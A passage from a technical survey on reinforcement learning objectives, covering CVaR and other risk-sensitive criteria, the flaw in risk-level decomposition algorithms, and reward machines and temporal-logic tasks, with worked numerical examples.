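Ni and Lai go further and assume that the agent sees no numerical rewards. After each run, a person compares it with a fixed reference run, and an adversary may reverse a limited number of these judgements. The agent estimates the rewards from the comparisons and uses them to update the amount still missing, so a false judgement can corrupt its memory as well as its goal. Errors about bad runs are especially harmful because CVaR weights these runs by up to 1/τ. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons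 it is still very uncertain about. In experiments with four kinds of attack, this consistently reduced the losses compared with weighting all comparisons equally.

### Variance and the problem of false peaks

A penalty on variance leads to a similar search. The variance of G is the smallest value, over all b, of E[(G − b)²], and the minimum is at the mean. So for a penalty weight λ,

mean − λ · variance = max over b of E[G − λ(G − b)²]

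For each b, the right side is the average of a quadratic function of the total, which can be handled by including the stock in the state. Bäuerle and Ott credit Li and Ng (2000) with first solving mean-variance problems over several periods with MDP methods. Li and Ng's approach, called embedding, places the mean-variance problem in a family of problems with quadratic utilities.

In the earlier example, a coin pays 0 or 1 and the agent then chooses to receive 0 or 1. With λ = 4, choosing the opposite of the coin gives a certain total of 1 and a value of 1. Always taking 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its value is 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5.

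At b = 1 the best policy is to choose the opposite of the coin, which scores 1. As b increases, the best score falls to about 0.44 at b = 1.375, where the best policy changes to "always take 1". The best score then rises to a second peak of 0.5 at b = 1.5.

A common method alternates between setting b to the mean of the current policy and finding the best policy for that b. Neither step ever makes the objective worse, but the method can stop at a poor policy. If the designer starts from the policy with the highest expected total, which is to always take 1, the mean is 1.5. The best policy at b = 1.5 is again to always take 1, so the method stops at half the achievable value. To avoid this, the designer has to try values of b across the whole range.

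### A family of objectives

CVaR and the variance penalty are both optimised certainty equivalents, objectives of the form

max over b of [b + E[u(G − b)]]

for some function u. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, use this form as their general definition of risk sensitivity. Without discounting, the designer can always let the stock start at −b and give u(final stock) as the reward at the end.

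| Objective | u(x) | Best b |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | min(x, 0)/τ | The τ-quantile |
| Mean − λ · variance | x − λx² | The mean |
| −(1/λ) · ln E[e^(−λG)] | (1 − e^(−λx))/λ | The value of the objective |

The third objective, the entropic risk measure, is the exponential utility on a different scale. Changing b multiplies every policy's average exponential utility by the same factor, so the same policy is best for every b. This fits Marthe and colleagues' result that an exponential utility needs no stock. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses a still more general form, in which a parameter θ selects the function of the accumulated cost and the state includes that cost.

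The outer search over a threshold s also works with other summaries of the past, such as a running maximum. In *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021) consider the highest water level in a stormwater system, because the extent of a flood depends more on the peak than on the sum of the levels. They minimise the average peak over the worst fraction of cases by adding the running maximum to the state and searching over s. *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting* (2021) uses the same running maximum for an infinite time horizon.

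The running maximum could start at the threshold s. Its final value is then s plus any amount by which the peak exceeds s, so each s is again a different starting point in the same problem.

Ratios need a different formula. Nägele and colleagues maximise the average of each run's own Sharpe ratio, which one reward can express. An investor may instead care about the mean of the total across many runs divided by its standard deviation. If the mean is positive, a policy with a higher ratio also has a higher value of E[G]²/E[G²], and

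E[G]²/E[G²] = max over b of E[2bG − b²G²]

The search therefore works here too, with b limited to positive values. In the coin game, always playing safe gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Their ratio, 2, is the highest of any policy in the game, and E[G]²/E[G²] is 0.8.

A ratio of two averages, such as parcels delivered per hour, can be optimized without adding accumulated reward to the state. The designer guesses a rate λ, then gives a reward of 1 per parcel and subtracts λ per hour. If the best expected total is above 0, some policy has a higher rate than λ, so she raises λ, and if it is below 0, she lowers λ.

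### When the parameter enters as a minimum

The proof for CVaR works because CVaR is a maximum over b. Other objectives are minima over b, and a policy that is optimal for the best b may then perform badly on them.

A research group that runs many experiments and follows up only the better half might care about the average of the best half of outcomes. For the best fraction τ, this average is

min over b of [b + (1/τ) · E[(G − b)⁺]]

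Suppose τ = 0.5 and the agent has two options. Option A gives 10 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its best half averages 5. Option B always gives 4. If the agent chooses A with probability 2/3 and B otherwise, the outcomes are 10 with probability 1/6, 4 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 1/2. The best half is then all the 10s and 4s, which average 6, so the mixture is better than either option alone.

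| Policy | Average of the best half | Score at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 6 |
| Option B | 4 | 6 |
| A with probability 2/3, otherwise B | 6 | 6 |

For each b, the designer can again calculate the best score of any policy, but now she has to find the b that makes this best score lowest. That is b = 2, with a score of 6. This value is correct as long as the agent may randomise, because the score is linear in the mixing probability and convex in b, so a minimax theorem allows the two optimisations to be swapped. But at b = 2, A, B and all their mixtures get the same score, so an agent trained on this reward could end up with any of them.

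To find the right mixture, the designer must also require that b = 2 separates the best half of the outcomes from the rest, a condition that the reward doesn't contain. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the probability of an outcome above 2 is p/4 + (1 − p), which equals one half only at p = 2/3.

Ávila Pires and colleagues introduce a risk-seeking variant of CVaR as one application of their planning method. For an objective like the average of the best half of outcomes, the planner has to choose the right initial stock and also break ties at random with the right probabilities.

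Some earlier objectives that need randomness are also minima of this kind. The smaller of two expected returns is the minimum of wJ₁ + (1 − w)J₂ over weights w between 0 and 1. The entropy of visited states is the minimum of its tangents, which is why the method of Zahavy and colleagues returns a mixture of policies.

Near-optimal policies also lose their guarantee. Because the objective takes a minimum over b, a policy's score at a fixed b is never lower than its true value, so all errors are overestimates. In the example, option B is exactly optimal for the reward at b = 2, but its best half averages 4 when 6 is possible.

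## Tracking the remaining risk level for tail-risk objectives

When the stock serves as the memory for CVaR, it can be as large or as negative as the accumulated reward. This range has no natural limits, so the designer has to choose a new planning grid for every problem. Another method instead tracks the risk level, which is the fraction of worst cases the agent still has to guard against. It starts at τ and always stays between 0 and 1.

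### Dividing the worst cases among next states

The method uses a second formula for CVaR. In this formula, CVaR is the lowest expected return that an imaginary adversary can cause by changing the probabilities of histories. The adversary may multiply each history's probability by its own factor between 0 and 1/τ, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. With τ = 0.5, the adversary doubles the probability of the worst half of the outcomes and reduces the probability of the rest to 0.

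Pflug and Pichler (2016) showed that the adversary can do this one step at a time. At a risk level of y, he gives each possible next state s′ a new level y′(s′) between 0 and 1. The new levels must average y when weighted by the transition probabilities p(s′). This multiplies the probability of reaching s′ by y′(s′)/y. For a given policy, without discounting,

C(s, y) = min over y′ of Σ p(s′) · (y′(s′)/y) · [r + C(s′, y′(s′))]

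where C(s, y) is the CVaR at level y of the return from s onwards.

In the coin game with τ = 0.5, if the policy gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 2, the adversary can assign level 1 after a 0 and level 0 after a 2, which makes the 0 certain. At level 1, the CVaR is the gamble's plain average, 1.5, which matches the policy's worst-half average from the first section.

### Value iteration against an adversary

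Chow and colleagues turned this decomposition into a planning algorithm in 2015. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, describe it as a game in which the agent and the adversary take turns. The agent sees the state and the risk level and picks an action, and then the adversary divides the level among the next states. The value of the game is

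V(s, y) = max over actions of min over y′ of Σ p(s′) · (y′(s′)/y) · [r + V(s′, y′(s′))]

For the coin game, this gives 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 at τ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the same values as the search over b.

The algorithm was attractive because it needs no search over b and can use the same grid of levels between 0 and 1 for every problem. It also seemed to produce one policy optimal for every initial risk level. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call this a "massive advantage" over the method of Bäuerle and Ott, which they describe as limited to a single initial level. The advantage was smaller than that in fixed-length tasks, because one backward pass over the amount still missing also covers every risk level.

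### The exchange that fails

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm can give the wrong answer. In their example, the objective is the average return over the worst half of outcomes, and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it always receives 10.

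An agent that takes the sure 0 has a worst-half average of 0. For an agent that gambles, the worst half consists of all the −50s, which have probability 0.2, and some of the 10s:

(0.2 · (−50) + 0.3 · 10) / 0.5 = −14

Mixing the two actions can't help, so the best possible value is 0. The algorithm, however, computes a value of 4.

Suppose the adversary assigns risk level y to the first state, which leaves 1 − y for the second. The expected return is then 10 − 10y if the agent takes the sure 0. If the agent takes the gamble, the expected return is 10 − 60y when y is at most 0.4 and 90y − 50 when y is larger.

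| Level in the first state | Sure 0 | Gamble | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If the agent always takes the sure 0, the adversary chooses y = 1 and the agent gets 0. If the agent always gambles, the adversary chooses y = 0.4 and the agent gets −14. But in the algorithm the agent picks its action after seeing y, so at y = 1 it would gamble and get 40. The adversary's best choice is therefore y = 0.6, where the agent gets 4. The real environment has no adversary whose choice the agent could observe.

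In general,

max over policies of min over y′ ≤ min over y′ of max over policies

Chow and colleagues assumed that the two sides are equal, a condition called a saddle-point property, but here the left side is 0 and the right side is 4.

A finer grid doesn't eliminate this gap. The algorithm computes 5 if the adversary can only choose multiples of 0.25, and 4 if it can only choose multiples of 0.1. Since 4 is the exact minimum over all levels, no finer grid can give a lower value.

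The algorithm can also choose a bad policy. In a second example by Hau and colleagues, the second state always pays 200, and the agent has three options in the first state: a sure 0, a small gamble that pays −100 or 400 with equal chance, and a large gamble whose reported values fit a payoff of −600 with probability 1/4 and 600 otherwise. The small gamble has the best worst-half average, 50, and the other two options each have 0. The algorithm computes a value of 100 and never selects the small gamble. The loss has no upper limit. If the large gamble's stakes rise from 600 to 1,000, the algorithm still computes 100, but the gamble's true worst-half average falls to −100.

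Hau and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the error because the decomposition is correct for evaluating a policy and fails only when used to optimize one.

### Quantiles and the entropic value-at-risk

A similar method does work for the value-at-risk, the quantile objective from the previous section. A policy's τ-quantile (the highest, if there are several) is at least z if its probability of finishing below z is at most τ. The risk level is then the allowed probability of failing, meaning finishing below z, and the planner divides it among the next states. To get a median of 3 in the coin game, the planner can allow the agent to fail half the time after a 0 and never after a 2. The average failure probability is 0.25, within the permitted 0.5.

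The planner chooses both the actions and the division of the risk level to maximise the same quantile, with no adversary, so the two maximisations can be done in either order. Once the division is fixed, the planner can solve a separate problem for each next state, and the quantile is the lowest of the results.

Even so, Hau and colleagues corrected the version Li and colleagues published in 2022. A quantile isn't always unique. If a fair coin pays 0 or 1, for example, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. Li and colleagues stated their result for the lowest quantile, but their formula is correct for the highest. For the lowest, the average allowance has to stay strictly below τ.

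For the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), the adversary may choose any probabilities whose relative entropy from the original ones, a measure of how far they have moved, is at most −ln τ. Ni and Lai proposed a decomposition of EVaR in a separate 2022 paper, but it has a worse flaw than the CVaR decomposition because it is wrong even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues show this with an environment that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and leaves the agent no choice. At τ = 0.75, the proposed formula gives 1/3, while the true EVaR is about 0.14. Hau and colleagues also derive a formula that is correct for evaluating policies but fails for optimising them, for the same reason as with CVaR.

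The designer can still optimise EVaR by a parameter search, because it equals

max over β > 0 of −(1/β) · ln(E[e^(−βG)]/τ)

For each β, the best policy is the one that maximises an exponential utility, which needs no stock in undiscounted tasks.

### One risk level, three best actions

Godbout and Durand prove that no algorithm using this state, including a better one than the algorithm that failed, can deliver the promised policy for all initial risk levels. In the example with the sure 0 and the two gambles, they find the best policy for each τ and then calculate how much of the risk level that policy's worst outcomes use up in the first state.

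| τ | Best action in the first state | Risk level there | Amount still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Sure 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Small gamble | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.75 | Large gamble | 0.5 | 600 |

A policy that sees only the state and the risk level would have to take three different actions at level 0.5. The last column gives the stock, which the stock-based method uses as its memory. The agent has received no reward yet, so the stock is the best b for each τ. These values differ, so a single policy that sees the state and the stock can be optimal for all three risk levels.

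Godbout and Durand also explain when the algorithm's value for a policy is too high. For any policy and τ, every complete history gets a final level, which is the share of its probability that belongs to the worst fraction τ of outcomes. The value is correct if and only if the designer can fill in the earlier levels so that three conditions hold:

- the level starts at τ and ends at the right final level for every history;
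- each level is the average of the levels that can follow it;
- at each level, the policy prescribes the action that the agent actually takes in that history.

In the first counterexample, suppose the algorithm's policy breaks the tie at y = 0.6 by choosing the sure 0. All runs through the first state then end in the worst half, so the level there must be 1. But at level 1 the policy chooses the gamble, which violates the third condition. This is why the value is 4 when the true worst-half average is 0.

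Policies that ignore the risk level always satisfy the third condition, and some policies that use it do too. In the three-action example with τ = 0.5, one such policy takes the small gamble at levels of 0.5 or more and the sure 0 below that. This policy is optimal and its computed value of 50 is correct, but the algorithm discards it after giving another policy an incorrect value of 100. Godbout and Durand leave open whether every policy that depends on the history has a correctly valued counterpart of this kind. They recommend searching for a policy for one chosen risk level at a time, though they still find it practically appealing to use a variable that is always between 0 and 1.

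### How to check a summary

The stock depends only on rewards the agent has already received, but the risk level also depends on what the agent will do next. In the first counterexample, the worst half of the outcomes gives the first state a risk level of 1 if the agent takes the sure 0 and 0.4 if it gambles. The agent would therefore have to know its choice before it could compute the risk level on which that choice depends.

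More generally, a summary is sufficient only if the best continuation depends on the history through the current state and the summary alone. A designer can check a proposed summary in three steps:

1. The new summary must follow from the old one and the latest step, by a rule that doesn't mention the policy.
2. The state, the summary and the action must predict the next state and the reward as well as the full history does.
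3. If two histories end in the same state with the same summary and the same number of steps left, the objective must rank all continuations the same way after both.

For an expected utility u, the third condition holds if any two such histories h and h′ have numbers a > 0 and d such that, for every continuation k,

u(h·k) = a · u(h′·k) + d

The undiscounted stock satisfies this with a = 1 and d = 0 for any function of the total, because histories with equal totals still have equal totals after the same continuation. One pair of histories is enough to show that a summary fails. Suppose the coin in the coin game could also pay 1, and the designer wants a total of at least 3. A bit that records whether the agent has received anything has the same value after a payment of 1 as after a payment of 2. But the agent can reach 3 only by gambling after a 1, whereas playing safe guarantees it after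 a 2.

CVaR fails the third step even if the summary is the full history, as the coin game showed. The designer must therefore fix a parameter such as b, check the summary for the resulting expected utility, and then prove separately that searching over the parameter yields an optimal policy. Such a proof exists for b because b enters CVaR as a maximum. It does not carry over to the adversary's division of the risk level, which enters as a minimum, like the parameter for the average of the best half of outcomes.

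The true CVaR of the policy that an algorithm returns is also worth calculating. Chow and colleagues' algorithm, if computed exactly, never gives a value below the best achievable CVaR, because the minimum of the maxima is at least the maximum of the minima. The returned policy therefore falls short of the optimum by at most the difference between the computed value and its true CVaR, and it is optimal if the two are equal. In the coin game, both are 1.5 at τ = 0.5. In the three-action example, the difference is 100 and the actual shortfall is 50.

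### What survives of the earlier results

The counterexamples contradict the optimality theorems of Chow and colleagues and the claims of several papers that relied on those theorems. Hau and colleagues name a faster version of the algorithm by Stanko and Macek (2019), work by Ding and Feinberg, a safety analysis by Chapman and colleagues (2019), and an extension by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) to environments the agent doesn't fully know. Jin and colleagues (2019) had applied the algorithm to motion planning for automated vehicles. Pflug and Pichler's decomposition remains valid for a fixed policy, and the methods based on accumulated reward are unaffected because they never exchange a maximum and a minimum in this way.

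The 2022 paper by Rigter and colleagues states the refuted theorem as a proposition, so its guarantee of an optimal CVaR no longer holds, but its main idea does not depend on the theorem. Several policies can share the best CVaR, and Rigter and colleagues propose choosing the one with the best expected cost. Chow and colleagues' algorithm doesn't do this. Once the adversary has assigned a level of 0 to a state, the agent prepares for the worst possible outcome from there on, even if no remaining outcome could affect the CVaR. Rigter and colleagues' modification improved the expected cost in all four of their test problems, which included route planning with real traffic data.

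The coin game with τ = 0.25 has this problem. The best CVaR is 1, which requires playing safe after a 0. After a 2 the risk level is 0, so the algorithm also plays safe to avoid a total of 2. But a total of 2 is outside the worst quarter of outcomes, and gambling after a 2 would raise the expected total from 2 to 2.25 without lowering the CVaR.

The designer can get the same improvement from the stock. At the best b, which is 1, the agent has no shortfall after a 2 whatever it does, so she can break the tie by expected total. In a task of fixed length, she can always minimise the expected shortfall first and maximise the expected total second. If several values of b are equally good, she has to do this for each of them and keep the policy with the highest expected total.

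## Tracking task progress with an automaton

The stock and the risk level can take many values, but for a task about the order of events, a short list of stages is often enough memory. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, showed that an algorithm can work out these stages and build the larger state from the designer's description of the behaviour she wants to reward.

### Rewards for formulas about the past

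Bacchus and colleagues express rewards in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. Their logic refers only to the past, because an agent should earn rewards for what it has already done. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has the operators "previously" (one step ago), "once" (at some time so far), "always" (at every time so far) and "since". The designer assigns a reward to each formula, and at every step the agent receives the sum of the rewards for the formulas that hold.

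Suppose a robot should bring coffee only if somebody has asked for it and is still waiting. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, use this task as their main example. Let C hold in every step in which somebody asks for coffee, and G in every step in which the robot brings it. The formula for a welcome delivery is

G and previously (not G since C)

The part in brackets holds if C held at some time and G has not held at any later time. The simpler formula "G and once C" would reward every delivery after the first request. Bacchus and colleagues also give formulas that reward faster delivery. If three formulas reward a delivery within one, two and three steps of the request, a delivery after one step earns all three rewards and a delivery after three steps earns only the last.

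The algorithm finds what the agent must remember by working backwards from each formula to what must have held one step earlier. "Not G since C" holds now if C holds now, or if G does not hold now and the whole formula held one step ago. One bit is therefore enough to track it, and that bit follows the same update rule as the parcel bit m in the first section. The algorithm labels each state with the formulas of this kind that hold, keeps only the labels that can actually occur, and can then merge labels whose differences don't affect future rewards. The number of labels can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. For example, to reward the agent whenever P held exactly n steps ago, the algorithm must distinguish 2ⁿ recent pasts.

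### From formulas to automata

Later researchers mostly use linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which describes a run forwards from its start, with operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) translates formulas in LTLf, or in an extension called LDLf, into finite automata. Such an automaton has a finite number of nodes and a rule that gives the next node for each event. It is in an accepting node exactly when the run so far satisfies the formula, and the agent then receives the formula's reward. According to Gaon and Brafman, LDLf can express exactly the conditions that regular expressions can, which are also those that finite automata can recognise.

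A reward machine attaches rewards directly to the automaton. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), each node has its own reward function on the environment's transitions, so an ordinary Markov reward is a reward machine with a single node.

For the coffee task, suppose that a bell rings in each step with probability 1/4. When it rings, the robot spends the step taking the order. Otherwise the step is quiet, and the robot can bring coffee or do nothing. One delivery serves everybody who is waiting. The machine needs two nodes:

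| Node | Bell rings | Robot brings coffee | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waiting | Go to "somebody waiting", reward 0 | Stay, reward −1 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Somebody waiting | Stay, reward 0 | Go to "nobody waiting", reward 1 | Stay, reward 0 |

The product MDP pairs each state of the environment (ringing or quiet) with each node of the automaton. Its rewards depend only on the current pair and the action, so any ordinary MDP algorithm can solve it. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best achievable returns are as follows.

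| State | Node | Bring coffee now | Do nothing now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Nobody waiting | −0.4 | 0.6 | Do nothing |
| Quiet | Somebody waiting | 1.6 | 1.2 | Bring coffee |
| Ringing | Either | Not possible | 1.2 | Take the order |

For example, a delivery to somebody who is waiting earns 1 immediately. Afterwards nobody is waiting, and the future is worth 0.8 × (1/4 × 1.2 + 3/4 × 0.6) = 0.6, for a total of 1.6.

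All quiet steps look the same to an agent that doesn't know the node. If it brings coffee in every quiet step, only a quarter of its deliveries are welcome and it loses half a point per quiet step on average, so it does better by never bringing coffee. If the bell rang in three quarters of all steps, it would do better by always bringing coffee. Gaon and Brafman describe the same two outcomes and say that the choice depends on how often people ask and how costly coffee is to make. Without memory, the most the agent can earn in the long run is about 0.06 per quiet step, by bringing coffee at random in about 14% of quiet steps. An agent that knows the node earns 0.25.

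### What a reward machine recovers

Two histories can share a node in a reward machine when every continuation leads to the same later rewards after both, which is also the condition for sharing a state. If this condition groups all histories into finitely many classes, a reward machine can use those classes as its nodes. A machine with n nodes can distinguish at most n classes, so reward machines can express exactly the rewards that depend on the history through finitely many classes.

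For these rewards, the product MDP ranks policies as the original rule does. Every run earns the same rewards under both, so every policy has the same expected return, as Bacchus et al. and Alur et al. prove. For the same reason, every policy has the same distribution of returns under both. A designer who wants to improve the worst tenth of outcomes in the coffee task can therefore add a stock to the product state and search over b as before.

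If each request required its own cup, the number of unserved requests could grow without limit. That would create infinitely many classes, so no finite automaton could track the count.

The designer can also keep the automaton outside the agent. De Giacomo and colleagues give the agent only its usual observations and the automaton's current node, while a separate component, the "restraining bolt", monitors other features of the world and gives extra rewards. In the video game Breakout, they required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. With the same bolt, an agent that could only move the paddle and another that could also shoot both learned to do this on small walls of 4 × 5 and 4 × 6 bricks.

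In another test, a party robot had to serve two people one drink and one snack each, with no alcohol for minors. Only the bolt had access to the guests' ages. The robot could still learn the rule because each person sat at a known table, so their position identified them. If the guests moved around, the robot couldn't tell a minor from an adult before serving, even if it knew the node.

### Tasks that never end

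Some requirements concern infinite runs. "Return to the charger for ever" means that the robot must visit the charger infinitely often, with no limit on the time between visits. No finite history can satisfy or violate this requirement, because a robot that has never charged may still start, and one that has charged a thousand times may stop.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) on infinite runs expresses the requirement as "always eventually charger". The corresponding Büchi automaton marks some transitions as accepting and accepts a run that takes accepting transitions infinitely often. For the charger, one node is enough, with an accepting transition for every visit. The agent needs no memory of its past, so if a reward fails to express this task, the cause must be something other than a lack of memory.

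"Eventually stay in the goal area for ever" is harder, because a Büchi automaton whose next node is always determined can't express it. One alternative is a Rabin automaton, which has several pairs of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions from the first set only finitely often and transitions from the second set infinitely often. An earlier method chose one pair, then penalised transitions in the first set and rewarded those in the second. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) shows a flaw in this method with an example in which a robot has to stay for ever in one of two good cells and avoid a bad one. Its first move takes it to one of the good cells at random, and it is certain to succeed if it stays there. Rewarding only one of the good cells makes the robot leave the other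 and try again, at the risk of entering the bad cell. If both directions are equally likely at each move, it succeeds only two thirds of the time.

Hahn and colleagues instead use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which makes a single guess. For the goal area, it stays in a first node until it guesses that the agent will never leave the area again, then moves to a second node. There, every step in the area is accepting, and leaving the area rules out acceptance. In the product, the agent makes the guess by taking an extra action. A wrong guess can make a run fail when it could have succeeded, but it can never make a failed run count as a success. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also turns LTL requirements into these automata, because Rabin automata and general Büchi automata cause difficulties in reinforcement learning.

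### Turning "infinitely often" into a reward

Hahn and colleagues show that the obvious reward, 1 for each accepting transition, can lead to the wrong policy. For example, suppose one robot always charges every ten steps, while another has a 0.5 probability of charging at every step and otherwise never charges. The first robot always satisfies the requirement and the second satisfies it with probability 0.5, but their average rewards per step are 0.1 and 0.5. Raising the discount factor towards 1 doesn't help, because discounted returns then rank the two robots in the same order as the averages.

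Their solution adds to the product a final state that the agent never leaves. Each accepting transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1, and the agent's goal is to reach that state. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1. A run with only k of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which approaches 0 as ζ approaches 1. Rewarding each accepting transition with 1 − ζ, and discounting by ζ at those transitions only, has the same effect. Bowling and colleagues allow rewards of this kind, with a discount that depends on the transition.

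Hahn and colleagues prove that every environment has a threshold above which ζ gives an optimal policy. If f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions that a policy makes before its run settles into its long-term pattern, and δ is the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best, it is enough that

(1 − ζ) · f < δ

The designer has to know the environment to check this condition. Suppose that a robot can choose between two routes. The first strands it immediately half the time and otherwise leads to a charger that works for ever. The second leads to a charger that breaks for good with probability ε after each visit, so the robot never charges infinitely often. The chance of reaching the final state is 0.5 on the first route and

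(1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ + ζε)

on the second. With ζ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this is about 0.91, so the robot takes the route that is certain to fail. It chooses correctly only if ζ is above 1/(1 + ε). Whatever ζ the designer picks, a small enough ε defeats it, and she doesn't know ε in advance. According to Alur and colleagues, a similar method with two discount factors has the same weakness, and practitioners simply set the parameter to a large default value.

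If some policy satisfies the requirement with certainty, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory. Such a policy existed in 19 of the 21 small environments in which Hahn and colleagues tested the method, so their good results are weak evidence about the threshold. Learning could still be difficult in these cases. In one environment, a path with many accepting transitions led to failure, while a path with none at first led to certain success. With low values of ζ, the learning algorithm rated both paths equally and chose between them at random.

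### Why no discount factor is safe

Discounting can favor a policy that is less likely to complete a task, even when the task requires only one event. Suppose a robot should eventually reach a goal, and it receives a reward of 1 on arrival with a discount factor of 0.99. A route that certainly arrives after 100 steps is worth about 0.37. A shortcut that arrives after one step half the time, and otherwise never, is worth about 0.5, so a robot that maximizes discounted reward takes the shortcut.

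A higher discount factor would correct this case but fail with a longer route. Alur and colleagues prove that, for some sets of states and actions, every reward machine with a discount factor below 1 has transition probabilities under which it prefers the wrong policy. Their proof covers every bounded reward on the full history, so a larger state can't solve the problem. The same holds for safety tasks such as "never run out of power".

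The theorem requires one reward for all transition probabilities. If the designer knows the probabilities, she can find a discount factor that is high enough for that environment, but a learning agent usually has to start without knowing them.

### What an agent can learn about an endless future

The unknown probabilities also limit learning. Suppose a robot must never lose power and can use either of two sockets. One works forever, and the other fails with a probability of one in a billion per step. If the robot tests both sockets for a million steps in total, it has at most a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. If it sees none, it can only guess which socket is reliable, and the other is certain to fail eventually.

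An algorithm has a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee if, with high probability, it finds a nearly optimal policy after a number of trials that depends on the size of the environment and the required accuracy but not on the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues use a similar pair of environments to prove that no algorithm has such a guarantee for all safety tasks. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if, for some fixed N, the first N steps of a run always determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "Charge in each of the next two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually charge" and "never run out of power" do not.

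Algorithms for discounted rewards do have such guarantees, but only because discounting makes the difficulty unimportant. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for losing power, choosing the wrong socket lowers the discounted return by only about one ten-millionth, so an agent that chooses it is still nearly optimal.

Yang and colleagues describe several ways around the limit. A designer can use only formulas with a fixed horizon, accept an algorithm that may give no useful bound on its performance, change the objective, or assume more about the environment. A small assumption can be enough. For example, if she knows that every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 1%, then any particular outcome will occur at least once in 459 attempts with a probability of at least 99%.

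### Average reward

The long-run average reward weights early and late steps equally, which solves the problem for some tasks. To express "reach the goal at some time", the designer gives a reward of 1 at every step once the robot has reached the goal, and 0 before that. A run that reaches the goal has an average of 1 however late it arrives, so the expected average equals the probability of success. This takes one bit of memory, which records whether the robot has reached the goal. Alur and colleagues give the same construction for safety, with the rewards reversed.

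For "return to the charger for ever", they prove that no single reward machine works in all environments if it sees only whether the robot is charging. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 in every step that is less than 100 steps after the last visit. A robot that is guaranteed to charge every 1,000 steps averages only 0.1, while a robot that has a 50% chance of stranding itself and otherwise charges constantly has an expected average of 0.5. The second robot therefore scores higher, even though only the first is certain to keep returning. Adding nodes allows for longer gaps, but every finite machine has a limit.

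Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for an environment's states and actions could succeed without knowing the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can for every LTL requirement, and that rewards without memory are not enough in general.

Knowing the states and actions can help, as a small example shows. Suppose that a robot faces two doors, which may or may not lead to the charger, and returns to them after every charge. The machine remembers which doors have worked at least once and gives a reward of 1 in every step in which the robot charges or tries a door that has worked before. A door that opens once in a thousand attempts then leads to an average reward of 1, and a door that never opens leads to 0. The machine rewards the robot for continuing to do something that will lead to another visit to the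 charger, regardless of how frequent the visits are.

The 2024 paper also gives a learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in the limit. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, because the algorithm never establishes how close its current policy is to optimal. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also uses average rewards, with Büchi automata that are "good for MDPs", meaning that an agent can make the automaton's nondeterministic choices without knowing the future.

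### Missing memory or the wrong sum

A designer can tell the two kinds of failure apart by imagining that the agent's state contains its full history. In the coffee task, the failure then disappears, so the original state lacked memory. In the goal-reaching task, the failure remains as long as the designer discounts future rewards by a fixed factor. The table applies this test to the main examples.

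| Task | Nodes needed | Discounted sum | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for each welcome coffee | 2 | Exact, if the designer wants discounting | Exact, if she wants the average |
| Reach the goal at some time | 2 | Only with a high enough discount factor for the environment | Exact |
| Never run out of power | 2 | Only with a high enough discount factor for the environment | Exact |
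| Return to the charger for ever | 1 for the automaton | Only with a high enough ζ for the environment | Optimum only, with extra memory built for the states and actions |

A temporal logic formula only separates successful runs from failed ones. Bringing someone three welcome cups of coffee is better than bringing two, and bringing two is better than bringing one, but a single formula can give a robot's three runs only two different values. A reward machine can give each run a different value. Subramani and colleagues prove that LTL, reward machines and limit-average rewards can each express a task that the other two can't.

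The requirement to keep returning to the charger forever is also weaker than what most people want. A robot that charges once every ten thousand years satisfies it as well as one that charges every hour. An owner who cares about the delay can add a penalty of 1 for every step in which the last charge was more than 100 steps ago. This requires a counter with about 100 nodes, and an ordinary discounted reward on the product of the environment and the counter then ranks all policies by their total discounted penalty.

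## Objectives whose best policies need unbounded memory

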